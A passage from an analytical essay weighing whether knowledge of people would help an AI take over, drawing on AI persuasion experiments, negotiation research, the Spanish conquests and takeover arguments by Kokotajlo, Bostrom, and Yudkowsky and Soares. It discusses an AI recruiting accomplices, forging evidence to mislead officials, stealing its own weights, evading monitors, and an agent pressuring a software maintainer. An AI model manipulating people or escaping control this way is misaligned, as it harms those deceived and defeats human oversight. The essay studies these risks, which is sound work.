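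The comparison understates what a model can learn, because it covers only information supplied in advance. A model without a profile could still read what people wrote and adapt its replies. Adapting this way may explain some of the advantage of conversation over a single message, though a conversation also has room for more claims.

### Why the results differ

Chance probably explains much of the disagreement. The 2025 study was more than 80 times the size of the debate study, and its small gain is well within the range of effects that the debate study could not rule out. Other positive results come from fairly small samples. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones, but its 1,788 participants were spread over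 seven sub-studies, or about 255 each. Small studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published, so the published ones tend to overestimate effects.

The kind of knowledge may also matter. Age and party are crude guides to what will persuade someone, and Matz and colleagues used psychological traits instead. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) likewise found a small advantage for political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. But the 2025 study gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, which ought to be at least as useful as a personality score, and the gain was still tiny.

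A third possibility is that knowing the person matters more when the persuader can say little. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy and each person would be convinced by exactly one of them. A persuader who can make only one argument succeeds one time in ten by guessing, but every time if he knows the person well enough to pick the right one. If he can make all ten, he succeeds without knowing the person. Similarly, a defender with enough troops to guard all ten of her sites doesn't need spies.

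This would reconcile the debates with the long conversations, but it fits the 200-word messages less well, because they were also short and tailoring them to the reader did not help. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that better models or methods might still find an advantage for tailoring.

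Later work has not settled the question. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Appeals correctly tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies, as they had in the 2024 political experiment. If a correct profile gained 1 point over a generic appeal and a wrong one lost 3, using profiles would be better on average only if more than three-quarters of them were correct.

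Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether warnings help people resist advertisements fitted to their personality. The fitted advertisements kept their advantage despite the warnings. So a small advantage from personal data may survive its discovery, unlike the advantage from a broken cipher, which is usually lost once the other side finds out.

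### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide good evidence that something other than a better understanding of people explains why AI systems persuade them better than human experts do. Their experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

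The AI systems had instructions to persuade by providing information. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In a second study, the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared.

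Having to write slowly did not reduce whatever the AI knew about people in general. That knowledge may have helped it match world-class debaters, but it was not enough to beat them. The human persuaders' results also count against the idea that insight into individuals decides such contests. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying mostly on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own methods, and some may have turned to stories because facts were not working.

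The researchers do not claim to know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may simply look like a strong case. More claims may also make the AI more likely to include one the person finds convincing. If so, making many claims would substitute for knowing the person, and a persuader who could say less would gain more from that knowledge.

The second study also gave 43 of the debaters unusually good knowledge of their rival. They spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They could also see how far each of those conversations had shifted opinion. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims but were only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. They knew how the AI had won but lacked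 the means to do the same, because they could not type fast enough.

### Negotiation between people

Negotiators have a more obvious use for knowledge of the other side, since they need to find terms the other side will accept. In 2008 Adam Galinsky and three colleagues published three studies of whether it helps negotiators to think about the other side's point of view. In one, students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not reach a deal on price alone. But the seller needed money for a long sailing trip and work afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. A buyer who discovered the seller's needs could offer a job as part of the deal.

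Buyers told to imagine what the seller was thinking reached a deal about three-quarters of the time, compared with about two-fifths for buyers without this instruction. Buyers told to imagine what the seller was feeling fell in between. This effect is much larger than any in the political experiments, but the exercise was designed so that buyers could find the solution only by knowing the seller's interests. The gain also came from an agreement that suited both sides, so it is weak evidence about defeating someone who has nothing to gain from a deal.

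Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported in 2018 that imagining another person's perspective did not make people's judgements of that person more accurate, and if anything made them slightly less accurate. In 25 experiments, they asked people to read emotions from faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, or predict a stranger's or a spouse's preferences. Asking the other person directly did improve accuracy.

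The two findings are compatible because a negotiator can ask questions. Galinsky's instruction may have worked by making buyers curious enough to ask why the seller was selling, which the seller then told them. Similarly, GPT-5.4 in the hide-and-seek experiment used its opponent's true beliefs well when the researchers supplied them but was poor at working them out. An opponent in a real conflict, however, has good reason to lie or refuse to answer questions.

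### What these experiments leave out

The conversations were short, and their effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Hardly anyone has tested whether personalisation helps more over many conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) recorded people's psychological profiles and their discussions of one topic with the same AI model over four weeks, so researchers may be able to use its data to find out who changes their mind over time.

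Opinions given in surveys also predict actions poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and conversation types, and found that those that changed opinions most were not the ones that most often got people to act. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. The weak effect of personal data on opinions may therefore not carry over to actions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did measure one action, donating part of a £1 bonus. An AI given facts about what donations achieve raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers, but the donations were small and went to a popular charity.

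The participants had little reason to resist. They were paid to take part, not much depended on their answers, and nobody was arguing the other side. A guard asked to break a rule could lose his job, and he can consult a colleague before he answers. Facts about his debts or his resentment of his employer might matter far more than they would in a chat about housing policy, or they might be useless if no argument would move him.

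Every profile in these studies contained far less than a friend or spouse knows. But people also trust their friends, so if a friend proved persuasive, it would be hard to tell whether knowledge or trust was the reason. An experimenter could separate the two by giving a stranger the friend's knowledge, for instance by sharing years of the person's messages with their consent.

Finally, the experimenters decided whom each persuader would talk to, so they measured only the value of fitting a message to a given person. Knowledge can also help a persuader choose the person. In the 2025 study, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for everyone. A persuader who knew only who disagreed, and talked only to them, would have gained nearly 6 points more per conversation, over ten times the gain from personalisation. Some of that difference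 arises because people who disagree have further to move. Someone looking for an accomplice would want a different kind of person, and intelligence services put much of their effort into finding people with debts or grievances before they try to recruit anyone.

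## Whether knowledge is the binding constraint in AI takeover arguments

An AI system that had found accomplices would still need useful work for them, and writers on AI takeover disagree about how much it would need people at all. Three of the best-known arguments come from Kokotajlo, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). None of these arguments depends on premise 4, that knowing a target better makes an attacker substantially more likely to defeat it, though a reader can easily add that premise.

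### What the arguments rely on

Kokotajlo counts ignorance among the handicaps the conquistadors overcame, along with small numbers, infighting and only a modest lead in technology. He credits their success to that technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks came from experience of earlier conquests. He adds that an AI that escaped its training environment knowing only a few facts about its makers might still be dangerous if it learned quickly.

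A few months later Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror presents himself as the ruler each person can expect everyone else to accept, defeats one rival at a time, and brings the allies he gains from each victory into the next battle. He needs to know people well enough to judge who is ready to change sides, but he can learn this during the conquest.

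*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation most obviously requires knowledge of people. In Bostrom's scenario, it matters mainly early on, while people can still switch the AI off. By the end, the AI has weapons that nobody can resist. According to the summary, an AI that was good at AI research could also build the social skills it lacked. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument from the German university KIT, includes the premise that a superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control everything on Earth, including people, and knowledge of people is at most part of the cognitive means.

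Yudkowsky and Soares rely even less on the AI's understanding of people. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they expect a superintelligence to win because it could find strategies that no human can anticipate, think thousands of times faster, remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality. Their book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists four questions that the chapter itself answers, about fighting humanity, acting from inside a computer, impossible technology, and how long a decisive technological lead would take. None is about how well the AI would understand people.

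People matter more at the start of Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect an AI to begin by paying, persuading or blackmailing individuals. They cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an X account that asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. It didn't need to know who its donors would be, because it asked in public and willing people came forward.

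| Argument | Knowledge of people | Planning | Technology | Speed and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Learned during the takeover | Better than the defenders', but not by much | Somewhat better | The attackers may be few |
| Bostrom | Useful while people can still stop the AI | A superpower in its own right | Decisive at the end | Hacking and trade bring in more hardware |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Useful for getting the first helpers | Strategies that nobody foresees | Decisive at the end | Very fast thought and many copies |

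In the last two arguments, the AI could know much less about people and still win once it had its weapons, because an engineered plague, for example, would kill people even if the AI had never studied their politics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the contest with chess against Stockfish, a program that will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. Stockfish uses no information about the person it is playing. Both sides start with the same pieces, and Stockfish wins by finding good moves.

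Developers have tuned versions of another chess engine, Leela, to play people while starting a knight or even a queen down, and these versions have beaten strong players, mostly in fast games. An engine that assumed perfect replies would rate such a position as nearly lost. To win from it, an engine has to steer towards positions where people tend to make mistakes. An AI with no army or factories would also start far behind in resources, so this example supports premise 4 better than Stockfish does. But people facing such an AI might have options that a chess player lacks, such as reversing a decision, calling for reinforcements or unplugging the opponent.

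### Who understood whom in Mexico

Cortés landed in 1519 knowing little more than rumours of a rich empire, but he soon learned more through two interpreters he had found on the way. Malintzin, an enslaved woman, translated Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, into Maya. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had learned Maya after a shipwreck, then translated the Maya into Spanish.

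Cortés learned through them that the Totonacs near the coast resented paying tribute to the emperor Moctezuma. Spanish accounts say that he persuaded a Totonac town to arrest Moctezuma's tribute collectors, then secretly freed two of them and sent them home with a friendly message. Within a few months of his arrival, the Totonacs needed his protection and Moctezuma had a reason to think well of him.

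In *The Conquest of America* (1982), Tzvetan Todorov used episodes like this to argue that Cortés won largely because he was better at reading and manipulating signs. Cortés looked for information before gold, and he controlled what the Mexica learned about him. Moctezuma, in Todorov's account, turned to omens and tradition, which could not help him understand an event without precedent. If Todorov is right, the conquest is the best historical evidence for premise 4, and premise 2 is true only of the first few weeks.

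Inga Clendinnen disputed this picture in a 1991 essay, *"Fierce and Unnatural Cruelty"*. Much of the evidence for Cortés's mastery comes from his letters to the king, which he wrote to justify an unauthorised expedition. She argued that he misread a great deal. Cortés took Moctezuma's lavish gifts as signs of weakness or submission, when they were probably a display of wealth and superiority. He expected the starving city to surrender, as a European city might have, and could not understand why it kept fighting. Eventually he had to destroy the city he had hoped to present to the king.

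In *Burying the White Gods* (2003) and *Fifth Sun* (2019), Camilla Townsend rejects the other half of Todorov's contrast. The story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods appeared decades after the conquest. Moctezuma had the Spaniards watched from early on and received detailed reports. She thinks he let them into the capital for an ordinary political reason, which was that a costly battle close to home would have made him look weak to his subject cities. In her view, the Spaniards won because of their technology, including steel, horses, and ships that kept bringing men and supplies.

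Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) takes a position between these. It treats both the master communicator and total mutual incomprehension as myths, and explains the Spanish victories mainly by disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel weapons. The Spaniards joined wars that local rulers were fighting for their own reasons.

Todorov's critics seem to have the stronger argument about Moctezuma. The evidence on Cortés is more mixed, because he could misread gifts and still learn which groups hated each other. His side's ignorance also harmed him badly. In May 1520, while he was away from the capital, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred nobles at a religious festival, apparently believing that they were about to attack. The city rose, and the Spaniards lost a large part of their force when they fled. Ignorance may not be the whole explanation, since some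 accounts say that Alvarado had been told of a plot by the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, who knew the Mexica well.

Premise 2 describes the Spaniards when they landed, but not the coalition that took Tenochtitlan in 1521. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought in the final siege alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. These allies included the Tlaxcalans, who had been fighting the Mexica for generations, so the coalition as a whole knew its enemy very well.

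This does not rescue premise 4, because the Tlaxcalans had known the Mexica just as well before Cortés came, when the Mexica had them surrounded and cut off from trade. Knowledge was not Tlaxcala's binding constraint. The Spaniards brought weapons, horses and, on the lake, 13 boats that helped to cut the city off. They were also outsiders to every local feud, so cities that would never have followed Tlaxcala could follow them. Smallpox arrived in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, although it killed the Spaniards' allies too.

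Kokotajlo makes a similar point with a thought experiment. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, despite their "much better local knowledge". He concludes that they would have lacked cunning. They might equally have lacked neutrality or ships from Cuba, but in either case he does not expect local knowledge to have been enough.

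### Peru and the conquests that failed

In 1532, Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 soldiers. Atahualpa already knew that the Spaniards were few and mortal, because his envoy had visited them on the march and told him so. He planned to capture them, and came to the meeting at Cajamarca with thousands of mostly unarmed followers. Pizarro's men ambushed them and took Atahualpa prisoner.

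Atahualpa knew his opponent's numbers but not what such an opponent might do. Pizarro knew little about Inca society, but he had the example of Cortés, who had also seized an emperor. As far as anyone can tell, the Incas had never heard of that episode. What Pizarro learned from Cortés was about a type of situation more than about the Incas, and an AI could get similar knowledge from histories of coups, sieges and frauds. Kokotajlo notes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it.

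The defenders learned too. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had set up as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 after watching them for more than two years. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, largely by trapping them in mountain gorges where horses were of little use. But he could not retake Cuzco, which was on more open ground, even though his army far outnumbered the Spaniards.

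The Mapuche of southern Chile had more success. One of their war leaders, Lautaro, had been a groom to the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia and had learned how cavalry fought and how quickly horses tired. In December 1553 he sent his men into battle in waves, so that fresh fighters always met tired horses, and killed Valdivia and all his companions. Lautaro died in battle in 1557, long before the outcome was clear, but most of the Mapuche remained independent until the 1880s. Knowing the Spaniards helped, but the Mapuche also had time, and they had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to besiege.

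Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties of conquistadors found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, led one of them. In 1528 he marched about 300 men into Florida, looking for a rich country that did not exist, and lost touch with his ships. Four of the men reached Mexico eight years later. Better knowledge of Florida would have saved the others by keeping them from going, but it would not have made the conquest succeed.

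### How much room the conquests leave

The conquests show that an attacker can begin in ignorance and win, but they don't show how much its chances would have improved with more knowledge. Kokotajlo's use of them is in tension with premise 4. He argues that they were not flukes, because three conquerors from the same part of Europe succeeded within a few decades and hardly any failed against a comparable target. Suppose he is right, and an expedition like theirs would have succeeded eight times in ten. Perfect knowledge could then have raised its chances by at most 20 percentage points, and only if it had removed every cause of failure.

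If the conquerors' true chance of success was one in ten, knowledge could have raised it by up to 90 percentage points, but then they were very lucky and are poor precedents. If the conquests instead show that ignorant attackers win reliably, they leave little room for knowledge to improve an attacker's chances.

One could answer this by arguing that modern humanity is a much harder target than the Aztec empire, so an AI as ignorant as Cortés would probably fail and a well-informed one might not. That may well be true, but how much being well informed would improve the AI's chances then depends on what stops an attacker today, and there is no evidence about that from the sixteenth century.

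### The case against relying on intelligence

Several writers doubt that superior understanding of any kind leads to control. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that AI would not take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess". They think cleverness has diminishing returns in long-range planning, because the real world is too noisy for anyone to calculate far ahead. People could use AI tools for the short calculations where machines excel, and so keep up with an AI that pursued its own long-term goals. They add that the leaders of companies and countries do not seem to owe their positions to exceptional raw intelligence.

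In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, the research group that published Kokotajlo's essay, illustrated such limits with an idealised game of pinball. Each bounce off a round post multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five, so an initial error the size of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces. At that point nobody, including a superintelligence, can predict where the ball will go next. If human affairs are similarly unstable, as wars and markets probably are, a superintelligence could not predict them far ahead, however much it read about people.

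Both arguments count against a takeover plan that must work far into the future without correction, but they count less against an opportunist. A pinball player watches the ball and uses the flippers instead of forecasting 12 bounces. Cortés improvised when his plans went wrong, as they often did. An AI that received fresh information every minute and reacted at once would need only short forecasts. Its advantage would then come from current information and quick action, and the general knowledge of humanity in premise 3 would matter less.

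In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people can limit an AI system's power no matter how capable it becomes. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

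AI systems have already out-persuaded elite debaters, which casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. But those experiments did not ask people to do anything seriously against their own interests, so they did not test that prediction.

The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* objects that takeover stories treat intelligence as a force that acts directly on the world, when it is only potential power that someone must "painstakingly" put to use. Kraus applies this objection to Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Each step would be harder if companies and laboratories guarded their systems better, and if cheap language models checked everything the AI wrote for signs of a plot.

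Some of those obstacles are problems of means, such as a lock that nobody has a key to, but others depend partly on knowledge of people. If a technician has the key, knowing the technician can help an AI get it. Sceptics who say that intelligence is not power have therefore not shown that knowledge of people is useless, because it can let an AI use power that other people already have.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes one way of doing that in a government. An AI might use forged evidence to convince an official of a falsehood, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly working against him. To do so, it would need to know who advises whom and what the official already suspects. The experiments on personalisation found very small gains, but they tested policy arguments, not forged evidence about a colleague. An official can check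 such a claim with another source, but this doesn't help if that source is the same AI.

Converting most of a population looks much harder. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that religions have usually grown more through large families and conquest than by converting adults, who already hold competing beliefs. Its title, though, raises the worry that an AI might need only a modest advantage over human persuaders. Both points can be true if the AI needs a few hundred willing helpers rather than a majority.

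### Would one system avoid the failures of human organisations?

A defender of premise 4 can reply that most of the disappointing cases involved organisations that wasted what they knew. Israeli officers dismissed Hamas's plan, and American agencies in Afghanistan kept sending home the people who had learned something. An AI system running as many copies might share one memory across them, lose no experience to staff rotation, and act at once on what it knew.

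How much this would help depends on how badly human organisations use knowledge. In the invented example of the chain from information to victory, a side that was short of means won about 20 per cent of the time. If it never failed to collect, believe or use its information, it would win 27 per cent of the time. If each of those three steps had succeeded only half the time, perfecting them would raise its chance from about 3 per cent to the same 27 per cent. The reply is therefore much stronger if human organisations are usually very bad at using knowledge, but in both cases the lack of means keeps the chance of success below 30 per cent.

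Copies can also share a blind spot, a danger that human organisations partly avoid. If ten analysts each have a 30 per cent chance of dismissing a genuine warning and judge it independently, the chance that all of them dismiss it is about six in a million. If they are ten copies that reason in the same way from the same records, the chance is still 30 per cent. Human analysts are never fully independent, as October 2023 showed, but a few people in Israel did believe the warning. Copies of a system with a blind spot might all dismiss it.

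Current language models give some reason to expect such blind spots. In the simulated nuclear crises, models wrongly assumed that an opponent's restraint would continue, and one stayed restrained even though it recognised that others were exploiting its restraint. These failures look much like human disbelief and inaction, even though each occurred within a single system. Later models may do better.

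### Defeating people without governing them

Another reply is that counterinsurgency sets the wrong standard. The United States needed Afghans to support a government, join its army and report insurgents. An AI that only had to prevent people from stopping it would not need their consent, and would not have to understand their land disputes.

This is a good reason to think that takeover could be easier than winning a war like the one in Afghanistan. But it does little to defend premise 4, because an AI that could win with a plague or microscopic machines would depend less on its knowledge of society.

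An AI would need people's consent at least until it had machines to run power stations, make chips and repair both, because the workers doing those jobs could strike, sabotage the equipment or leave. Kokotajlo's preferred picture of a takeover includes this dependence. He imagines that a group of humans with AI advisers defeats everyone else, and that the advisers become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. Knowledge of people would matter a great deal to those advisers, as it does to any government.

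Even so, the AI might not need much knowledge of its own. For years after the conquest, the Spaniards in Mexico governed largely through native nobles and collected tribute through the existing system, leaving the details to people who already understood them. This gave them only loose control, and parts of the country stayed outside it for generations.

### When knowledge multiplies other advantages

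The best reply to the sceptics is that knowledge makes other advantages more effective, as it did for the strong defender with two sites. On this view, it doesn't matter that knowledge is weak by itself, since a takeover attempt would combine it with speed, numbers and technology.

But an attacker can also be so strong that knowledge no longer matters. Suppose that good knowledge of people triples an attacker's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

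| Chance of success without the knowledge | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |

The tripling is invented, but any fixed improvement in the odds gives the same pattern. Knowledge adds most when the contest is close.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the bottom row. Kraus quotes them as comparing humanity against a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern military, which would not need to study the regiment's customs to win. The sceptics describe something near the top row, where the AI lacks the means to win and understanding people better hardly helps. Despite their wide disagreement, both camps describe a world in which premise 4 is roughly false.

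Knowledge matters most in the middle row. Kokotajlo also puts the conquistadors there, describing their technology and cunning as better "but not that much better". Premise 4 should therefore matter most to people who expect the first dangerous AI systems to be only moderately superior to their opponents and to need human help. For such a system, knowing whom to approach and what each person wants could plausibly decide the outcome, though nobody has shown that it would.

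### People who change in response

What an AI learns about people from their writings describes how they behaved before it used that knowledge against them. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasting in 1976, arguing that statistical relationships that hold under one government policy may fail under another because people adjust. For example, office workers once trusted a familiar voice on the telephone, but as criminals began to clone voices, some firms started to require a second check before sending money. A model trained on the old habits would overestimate how well imitating a familiar voice works.

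Kraus thinks the Sable story neglects this. In it, the AI causes a plague and nobody suspects an AI, although by then the world would probably have lived through AI-driven job losses, scams and perhaps worse. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity responds badly to shocks. Both views are guesses about how quickly people would react, and an AI that thought much faster than people might finish before they reacted.

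Little of the recent evidence on AI agents bears directly on this question, because most of what became public in 2026 about agents acting outside their instructions concerned computer systems, not attempts to influence people. One exception is a UK AI Security Institute report of a software maintainer who refused to give in to an agent's pressure. One refusal is weak evidence of how often people would refuse, and an agent that can approach thousands of maintainers needs only a few to agree. But a maintainer who refuses can warn the others, and each further attempt reveals the agent to more people.

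The speed of the conquest mattered in the same way in the sixteenth century. The Mexica learned to zigzag away from cannon fire and to drive stakes into the lake bed against the Spanish boats, but their city fell about two years after Cortés landed, whereas the Mapuche had three centuries to adapt.
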